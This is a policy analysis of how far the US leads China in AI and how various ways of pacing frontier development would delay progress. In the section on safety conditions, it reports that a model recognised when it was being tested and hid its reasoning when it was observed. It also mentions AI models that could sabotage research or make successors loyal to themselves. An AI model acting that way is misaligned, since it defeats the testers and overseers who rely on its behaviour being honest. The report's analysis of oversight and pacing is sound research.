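On the same July day, scaling01 also placed Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on another popular index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis chooses its tests and their weights by hand, and gives 58% of the weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. Epoch uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the level of ability that best explains all of a model's results. A high score on an easy test therefore does little to raise a strong model's rating.

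The 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish made Kimi K3 look even stronger. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but none covered cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. Epoch tested the model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding and well behind in mathematics. For a decision about slowing down, the lead in the skills that make AI dangerous matters more than the average lead. ChinaTalk suggests that autonomous coding may be the most worrying skill, because it helps a model build its successor and attack other people's systems, and finds that China is closest to the United States in that skill. On that view, the seven-month average overstates the US lead where it matters most.

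### From computer chips to months

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, approached the question from the other end. It asked how large the lead ought to be, given how much compute each side has. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* both report its reasoning, which goes as follows:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
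2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months.
4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months.

A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so 13 months is 3.25 months per doubling. At that rate, winning back 6.5 months equals two doublings, or a factor of four, which agrees with 80,000 Hours' remark that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months is also the lag that 80,000 Hours reports from dozens of AI tests.

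The distillation step has the least evidence. The Institute for Progress relied partly on an experiment by DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The experiment shows that a weak model can learn quickly from a much stronger one, but it gives little evidence of how many months a company gains when its own model is already nearly as good as the one it copies.

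*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a useful head start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the copying Anthropic has disclosed likely had very mixed effects, and notes that it is hard to know what else the Chinese companies collected. ChinaTalk, by contrast, suspects that followers gain more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one of the ways they benefit from following the leader.

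According to Epoch AI's analysis, companies with little compute can try to make up for it by finding better algorithms and data sooner than their rivals, copying their rivals' innovations, or training on their rivals' models. Only the first gives them a chance of taking the lead, since the other two mainly help them catch up. Even a better method narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than its rivals, which can usually adopt it too.

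The 13-month figure also depends on whose compute is counted. Parrack compares all the AI compute in the two countries and gets an American advantage of 9 to 1. The 16 to 1 ratio compares the countries' leading AI companies, according to ChinaTalk, but 80,000 Hours quotes it as a ratio between countries, which makes the two counts look more contradictory than they are. Parrack also compares one leading American company with one Chinese counterpart and gets about 3.5 to 1. The AI Futures Project earlier used a ratio of 5 to 1 but expected a lead of only three to six months, partly because each country's chips are divided among many companies and other uses.

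The table applies the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling to each count, assuming the same rate holds for all of them.

| Compute compared | Ratio | Implied lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American and Chinese AI companies | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| All AI compute in each country, Parrack's count | 9 to 1 | 10.3 months |
| American and Chinese compute, AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | 7.5 months |
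| One leading company in each country | 3.5 to 1 | 5.9 months |

The last ratio gives a lead of 5.9 months, close to what Epoch and others observe, which leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. With the first ratio, distillation closes half the gap. A company trains its models on its own chips, which favours the last ratio. But companies in the same country also learn from each other's research, which favours a broader count. The agreement between the Institute for Progress's estimate and the measured lag therefore supports its distillation figure less than it first appears to.

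### Whether the gap is closing

Two government bodies tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 and came to different conclusions. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model was close to the best in mathematics, but in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development it was nearer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The Center also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder suspects that the Center has a political agenda, and notes that the gap had stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index.

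A few months later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months. The British figure covers a narrower set of skills. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish report on the study, describes single tasks such as finding security flaws and analysing encryption, along with longer attacks that the models carried out on their own.

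A Washington Post article republished by The Nightly describes the lead in cyber capabilities as the time governments and businesses have to strengthen their defences before attacks of the kind Mythos can carry out become widespread. Because the leading Chinese models have open weights, that time ends when anyone can download a model with the same skills. A shorter lag therefore gives defenders less time to prepare, even if China never takes first place.

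In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also found a short gap. It used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla estimated that task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in the second half of 2027. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

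By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described a gap that could grow to nine months, as the United States closed loopholes in chip rental and American companies made distillation harder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, and the nine-month figure depends on the new restrictions continuing to work. Epoch's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 gave a gap of six to seven months, about its average since 2023. That average has changed little so far, despite reports in the summer that the gap was collapsing and in the autumn that it was widening.

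### The gap between American companies

The company version of the argument against slowing depends instead on how far one American company is ahead of the next. Applying Epoch's rule to the scores in its table gives a rough estimate. Google matched OpenAI's o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro after seven weeks, Elon Musk's xAI with Grok 4 after 12 weeks, and Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after five and a half months. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Google and Anthropic both caught up within four months, and Google moved into first place.

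These gaps are shorter than most of those between the United States and China, but the ranges overlap. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 143.8, slightly below the 145.3 of a model Alibaba had released in July. The difference is well within the uncertainty of the scores, but it still shows that the United States can lead China even when the company considering a slowdown does not.

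A single company that stops for more than a few months would probably lose first place to another American company. The American lead would shrink much less, because it depends on the best remaining American model. If Anthropic had stopped releasing models in the summer of 2025, Epoch's figure for China's lag behind the United States would not have changed that year, since OpenAI, xAI and Google held the top scores.

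### Leads in models, compute and economic use

TIME asked Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, what the two countries are racing towards. He mentioned human-like general intelligence, robots and the use of AI across the economy. He said the United States leads on most measures, but that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have". A country can be ahead in one of these races and behind in another, and slowing the development of new models would not affect them all equally.

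The lead in compute is more durable than the lead in models, because a rival can steal a model by copying files but can't steal a data centre that way. Parrack puts the compute lead at several years. He estimates that a company with 3.5 times its rival's compute does research only about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5), because researchers can't simply divide the work among more machines. If America lost its lead in models, that extra speed could help to win it back.

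Compute also determines how much work a country can get out of its models. Even with equally good models, Parrack writes, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. His figure rises to 17 if China puts half its compute into research and one American company matches that amount, since (9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17. If four American companies each matched it, the ratio would be 14. The advantage also depends on what the US government lets China buy and rent, because 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027.

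Measures of economic use are more mixed. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Tom's Hardware reports that seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, were Chinese. But closed models took 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025, so heavy use of cheap models doesn't necessarily earn much.

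China is far ahead in new industrial robots, with 295,000 installed in the latest year counted, against 34,200 in the United States, according to The Next Web's (2026) summary of Stanford's index. The analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee that Beijing's "AI Plus" initiative aims to put AI to work in manufacturing, health care, research and government. If the benefits of AI come mainly from using it widely, a few months' difference between the best models may matter little. Parrack's version of pacing slows research while companies keep deploying the models they have, so it would put the lead in models at risk without directly reducing the use of AI.

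### What would count as far enough ahead

Qian examines several hidden strengths that people in Washington attribute to China, and argues that these people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the general picture.

*Talent.* DeepSeek has about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. According to Qian, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, though some prominent researchers have returned to China. Qian's evidence covers only people who had already moved to America, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top graduates are staying at home. That could help China over a decade, but it could hardly change who leads during a slowdown of a few months.

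China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Stanford's index describes the American grid as a possible bottleneck. Qian points to China's shortage of chips and notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of its power. As long as it lasts, the chip shortage is a convincing reason to discount China's lead in electricity. If Chinese factories learned to make enough good chips, cheap power would start to matter.

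*Data.* State surveillance and the content of Chinese apps probably help Chinese companies less than is supposed, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web and the companies rarely share the data they hold. Progress also depends less on raw text than it did. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that in early 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic used 67% of their combined compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It projects that this share will fall to 7% by late 2026, while the share for post-training, in which a model practises particular skills, rises from about 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised data, and Chinese companies still buy some of it from abroad.

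Qian concludes that the fear of China is mostly psychological, which would explain why nobody she asked could say how large a lead would be enough. The lead must cover the length of the planned slowdown, plus the possible error in measuring the lead, plus whatever margin the leader wants to keep at the end. A lead of seven months, with a possible error of two months and a margin of one, allows a slowdown of four months. With the same error and margin, the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research would need a lead of 15 to 27 months. Anthropic hopes that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The upper end of that range would cover one year but not two.

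These calculations assume that the follower continues at full speed whatever the leader does. They also use a single figure for the lead, though published estimates range from about one to 13 months.

| Who | Date | What the estimate measures | Months | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Lag of Chinese models on a broad index | 7 on average, 4 to 14 over time | Dates models from public release |
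| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, via The Decoder | Spring 2026 | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 | One model; the tester is a US government body |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 | Index favours short coding and agent tasks |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | Score rests on a few early results |
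| scaling01 | July 2026 | Time from the launch of Mythos Preview until a Chinese model matches it | 8.6 to 11 | Extends past trends |
| UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV | July 2026 | Lag of open-weight Chinese models, with a focus on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 | Narrow set of skills |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Lag of open models in the length of task they can do | 4.4 | Mozilla promotes open models |
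| Institute for Progress, via ChinaTalk | 2026 | Lead that compute implies, before and after distillation | 13 and 6.5 | Depends on whose compute one counts |
| ChinaTalk | Late 2026 | Epoch's average plus time in internal use | 9 | The two added months are a personal estimate |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Possible lag if curbs on chips and distillation work | Up to 9 | A forecast that depends on enforcement |

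## Ways of slowing down, and how much delay each one causes

A six-week stop can delay AI progress by six weeks or by three days, depending on what stops. A company makes its models more capable by running experiments, training new models and using its existing models to help with both. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) note that a measure slows development only if it reduces the inputs to this work, such as compute or labour, or makes companies use them less efficiently. The options under discussion in 2026 range from delaying public releases to a full halt, and each one stops more of a company's work than the one before.

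### Releasing a model later

A company can delay a finished model's public release while testers look for faults. Its own staff can still use the model immediately, including to build its successor. ChinaTalk does not count delayed release as pacing, because capabilities keep growing as fast as before, though it says US regulation is heading toward such delays. The delay does give testers and software makers more time to find and repair weaknesses.

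Any company can choose to release later, and a government could easily enforce such a rule, since everyone can see when a product goes on sale. A company can weaken the delay by selling early access to favoured customers. More seriously, some of the worst dangers arise before release. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were still in testing.

### Keeping a new model out of research

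Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a developer could immediately sell a model with significantly greater capabilities but could not use it to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend that period substantially. In the meantime, the company's researchers could keep working with help from older models.

In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a harsher version in *How to pace the US frontier*, under which only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier could help with AI research. They argue that this would slow progress and also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or make the next model loyal to itself.

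A company can adopt a waiting period without anyone's permission. Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait as an experiment, and its CEO, Amodei, said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the promise exempts alignment, security and safety work, and that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. Even an honest company would find it hard to separate exempt work from the rest, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better usually makes it more useful too. A less honest company could avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into small updates, none of which counted as "significantly greater".

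### Starting a training run later

A company can also postpone the pre-training of its next model, as Anthropic did when it moved a run from November 2026 to January 2027. This delays one very large computation, but in the meantime the chips can run experiments, researchers go on improving data and methods, and the company can keep improving its existing models through post-training.

The delay still helps security, because it gives the company time to protect the model file before there is a model to steal.

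Companies can delay a training run on their own. A government could order a delay only if it had legal power over training inside companies, which Amodei's proposal would create. A company can very easily make its promise to delay meaningless, because it sets both the original date and the new one. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date or will see the day the run begins.

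### Making progress depend on safety

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which a company whose model has capability X delays deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would first have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get such help from it.

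Under this kind of rule, a company has to pause only the model that crosses the threshold, and only until the missing safeguards are in place. A company whose safeguards are ready loses no time, so nobody can say in advance how much delay the rule will cause.

Companies can make these commitments themselves, and by 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed ones. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to make them bind more than one company. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with each other to pause under stated conditions. They could all hire the same auditor and pause together if any of their models failed its tests. Finally, the law could require both the tests and the pause. In Congress, the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic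 risk", with civil or criminal penalties for ignoring the order, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Companies can loosen the safety conditions they set for themselves. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar requirements, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Safety tests are also becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading.

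### Capping compute for research

Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company would move compute from capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) to customers and safety research. In their example, the share of compute used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The shares for safety research and for the filters that catch misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. Even a severe cap on capabilities research can therefore leave customers better served than before.

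The cap depends on what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That covers experimenting on algorithms, generating and filtering training data, training itself, and running AI models that help with any of these. It also covers answering customers, if the company later trains on those answers. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

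In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested instead that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that a company had published the code and results of its safety research, with few exceptions, rather than judge whether each project was really about safety. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would therefore have to share it with competitors.

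A company could voluntarily cap the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research and let outside auditors confirm it, or a law could impose the cap. The company could cheat by running research on chips the auditors did not know about. Even without cheating, the cap would loosen as the company's total compute grew. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. If a company whose compute grew at that rate cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of the total, it would have as many chips on that research as before the cut after about 11 months. It would still have far fewer than without the cap, but a regulator that wanted to hold the absolute amount steady would have to keep lowering the percentage.

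### Stopping completely

A full halt would stop every attempt to make frontier models more capable, including models that only the company's staff use. People could keep using existing AI such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Rodriguez explains, and businesses could keep finding uses for it. Lifland and colleagues would enforce a halt by making companies spend all their compute on customers, so auditors would not have to tell one kind of research from another. They see it as a stopgap until the government has rules ready under which training can resume.

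The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would permanently ban the development and deployment of "superintelligence". A summary of the bill defines this as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Companies could keep improving models below that level.

Companies that agreed among themselves to halt could run into legal trouble. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research protect such agreements only in part. A joint cap or waiting period would face the same problem.

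Lifland and colleagues think that the US government could already make companies slow down, with little preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog disagrees. The reader writes that nobody has ever used the existing laws to slow a technology, and that the Defense Production Act was meant to make factories produce more. Writing a new rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and a single judge could then freeze it. If the reader is right, a government that wants to be able to halt development quickly needs to pass a new law in advance. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, though less so than about international restraint, and says that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

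### What the delay estimates are, and what they assume

The AI Futures Project has modelled how long several of these measures would delay later stages of AI development. It considers AI research fully automated once a system matches the best human AI researchers. A later milestone is a system that can do nearly all white-collar work. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI models improve their successors faster and faster.

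| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
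| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The figures for waiting periods and for the training run are medians, and Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer wait come from wide distributions. They also assume that a company applies the wait to every small improvement, which he concedes is generous. He thinks the figure for the training run is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean call their one-year estimate rough.

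A two-week wait before using each new model delays progress several times as much as a single six-week postponement of a training run. The wait recurs with every model and holds back the models that do the research. During a postponement, the company puts the idle chips to other uses, and the run later benefits from what researchers learned in the meantime.

In a simplified example, waiting two months to use a new model for research delays the next model by one month. Suppose the next model needs eight months of research by people working alone. The previous model makes them twice as fast, and the newest makes them four times as fast. With the newest model they finish in two months. If they must wait two months before using it, they do four months' worth of work with the older model in that time, then finish the other four in one more month, for a total of three months.

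In general, the delay for each generation is

*wait × (1 − speed with the old model ÷ speed with the new one).*

If models hardly helped with research, the two speeds would be nearly equal and the wait would cause almost no delay. The delay grows as models do more of the work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is still unimpressed by the 14-day promise. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the dangerous level lies six generations of models away once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

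Cutting compute slows development less directly. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a project with a tenth of the research compute would go through takeoff, the stretch in which AI models rapidly improve their successors, about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Its model sets the rate of software improvement equal to research effort divided by a difficulty term, which rises as researchers use up the easier ideas. It also assumes that a project with fewer chips can build on all its earlier work. Real companies sometimes have to start again with a new design, which takes much longer with few chips, so a real cut might slow them more. Parrack's rule that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute would give a slowdown of only about 3.2 times.

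These results depend on how much compute AI research needs once models do the work. If testing each new idea takes a large experiment, a cap slows research a lot. Forethought, a research group, argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a shortage of compute probably would not stop rapid self-improvement until its late stages. If so, running fewer experiments would slow research less than supporters of a cap expect. But Larsen and Dean's cap also covers the compute that runs AI researchers, so fewer of them could run.

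*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, by contrast, that software cannot take off without more compute. Comparing models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families, it finds that the length of task a model can complete rises steadily with training compute. In its theory, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. If task length doubles every four months, it would then double every eight, and a sixteenfold increase would take 32 months instead of 16. If so, slower chip purchases would matter a lot, and a waiting period would have much less to delay.

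### Amodei's five principles, and the dispute over caps

Amodei's November essay outlines five elements that he thinks an effective American law should contain:

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that presents an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.
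3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company must admit the outside evaluators that Amodei called for in September.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* New models with significantly greater capabilities go through the 60 to 90 day waiting period.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* Development may go only as fast as safeguards improve. The government can block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security.

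Assessments, tests and evaluators take little time, and they slow a company only when somebody acts on what they find. Most of the delay therefore comes from the waiting period and the power to block. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report on Amodei's essay, adds that companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied with the new law. States could also pass stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar responds that Congress must ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

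Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators, and accepts the power to block despite what he calls many huge problems with it. He disagrees with Amodei over how to set the pace. Amodei prefers safety conditions, while the AI Futures Project prefers caps on research compute.

In August, Lifland and colleagues called a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors, their best guess at the ideal system. A company under such a limit would have a reason to choose a method that was safer but ten times less efficient. It would also have a reason to gather evidence of safety, since good evidence would let it speed up. A compute cap creates neither incentive because it slows careful and careless research alike.

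But somebody has to measure the risk. The August proposal gave "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example of a limit. A company that ran at that limit all year would have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Nobody can measure the danger precisely enough to enforce such a rule, and estimates such as Greenblatt's are only personal judgements. Measurement is harder still when a model recognises its tests, and officials under political pressure could distort a judgement more easily than a count of chips. For these reasons the group now thinks safety conditions are the wrong way to set the pace for the time being.

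The choice between a cap and conditions also decides what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the government must show that a model presents an unacceptable risk, development continues when there is doubt. A cap slows every company whatever the tests show, including one whose next model would have been harmless. Conditions could also slow development in doubtful cases if the law made companies prove their models safe, but most of the dispute would then be about what counts as proof.

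In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that passed one would face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. This avoids the drawbacks of a cap before there is a danger, but it works only if the thresholds come early enough. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly.

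### Whether a pause only stores up progress for later

The overhang objection is that a slowdown postpones progress, which then arrives all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much leading companies could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and the rules let them, especially by using more compute. Chip factories keep working during a pause and researchers keep having ideas, so companies could make months of progress in weeks when the pause ends. That would leave less time to react than if nobody had paused.

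Resources for AI can pile up without any policy. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expects computing power, energy supply and talent to keep growing through any plateau in AI and to be available for the next advance. Second Thoughts gives the years before ChatGPT as a past example. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast quantities of text already existed in digital form. Once companies saw how to use these resources for AI, they could expand very quickly. They had to discover that use first, but after a pause they would already know it.

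According to AI Impacts, a pause leads to a jump in progress only if somebody ends or evades the policy suddenly and AI development can catch up to roughly where it would have been. Ways of slowing down differ in how far they meet these conditions.

Delaying a release doesn't build up a backlog of research progress, though the public gets the new capabilities all at once. If Congress repealed a waiting period, companies could replace research models that were two or three months old with their newest ones, so they would gain little. The estimate for postponing a training run already includes the catch-up afterward, so six weeks of waiting sets progress back only a few days. When safety conditions block a model, chips and methods accumulate in the meantime, and the danger is that safeguards built for that model end up being used on a much stronger one. Requiring fresh tests for every new model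 would remove most of this danger.

A cap on research compute leaves a larger stock of chips that could be switched to research once the cap ends. The chips earn money from customers in the meantime, so companies have good reason to keep buying them. A company that went from using 15% of its compute for research back to 64% would have more than four times as much research compute overnight. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore proposes caps that rise over time, so that companies move the chips into research gradually. The full design has a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax, and a separate limit on single training runs in case the other two fail.

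A full halt builds up the most potential for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because neither chips nor ideas go into better models until it ends. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown lasting into the 2030s. Under the plan, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms would accumulate in public, and any government or company that broke the agreement could use them all at once. More countries and companies would also acquire enough chips to try this.

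According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 than it would have without the deal, and about 600 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2040. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. A reply points out that some steps take time however many chips there are. If researchers need a week to see the result of each attempt, they can fit only two rounds into two weeks, compared with 52 in a year. On that assumption even the 25-fold figure is too high, unless companies can replace most rounds by running many attempts at the same time.

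Negotiators can also guard against a sudden end to a pause by writing into the agreement how fast development may resume. Such a limit doesn't prevent cheating, so a long pause needs much better verification in its last year than in its first.

Even with a gradual return, a pause may do more harm than good. Suppose a six-month pause today shortens the most dangerous stage of development from 12 months to eight, because companies enter it with more chips and better methods. The pause gains six months now but loses four later, so it does harm if a month of safety work during the dangerous stage is worth more than one and a half months now. If Greenblatt is right that late months are worth more, an early pause is a poor choice for safety research unless the later stage shrinks very little. Lawmakers and diplomats have less reason to wait, because they can start work without the most advanced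 models.

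## Whether the follower keeps going when the leader slows

How much of its lead the leader loses by slowing down depends on how long it waits and how fast the follower moves in the meantime. Opponents of slowing usually assume that China would carry on at full speed. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls this assumption one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the United States and China.

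Chinese companies have slowed down before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023 they held back new models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Companies must still submit many tests, mostly about political content, but the approvals have become more like registration. China also may not be trying to overtake America. Astral Codex Ten, drawing mostly on personal conversations, describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which accepts models one or two years behind America's for about a decade while the country builds up its chip industry and uses AI in factories and weapons.

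An American government can't rely on Beijing's rules or restraint to slow Chinese AI companies. Those companies' dependence on American work is a better reason to doubt that they would keep going if American companies slowed down.

### How a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk calls this dependence drafting, after the cyclist who rides close behind another, where there is less wind, and keeps up with much less effort. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. A follower can draft in five main ways.

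American companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and the training rewards those that work. The failed attempts use a lot of compute. A company that uses distillation, training its own model on the finished answers, doesn't have to pay for those attempts. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes an early campaign in which Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic blamed three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, it had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. These are Anthropic's own figures, and Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because it changed the model's architecture.

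Distillation also has ordinary uses. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI offers customers tools for it. According to Interconnects, a company that lacks a full training set-up for some skill can improve enormously by copying the model that is best at it, but most distillation only uses a model to process and refine existing data. An older model could probably do much of that work, so slower progress at the frontier would hardly affect this kind of distillation.

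Methods spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct them from public information. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because other companies then put a lot of effort into repeating it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

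Partly for this reason, matching a model takes much less compute than building it first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score falls. It halves every two months under one way of combining the data, and every 2.9 months using the median. At those rates, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need four halvings, or about 8 to 12 months, to match the leader's score. The method doesn't separate copied ideas from the follower's own, so it can't show how much the halving would slow if the leader did less research.

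A follower can often get data and training environments for less by waiting. A training environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a piece of software, with a way of scoring the result. Frontier companies pay a premium for the newest ones, which sellers often offer more widely months later for much less. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical companies waits a few months and buys the same material at a tenth of the price. It gets the same training results and can spend the savings elsewhere.

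Spies can steal a model file or the methods behind it. Parrack, citing a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, writes that frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state.

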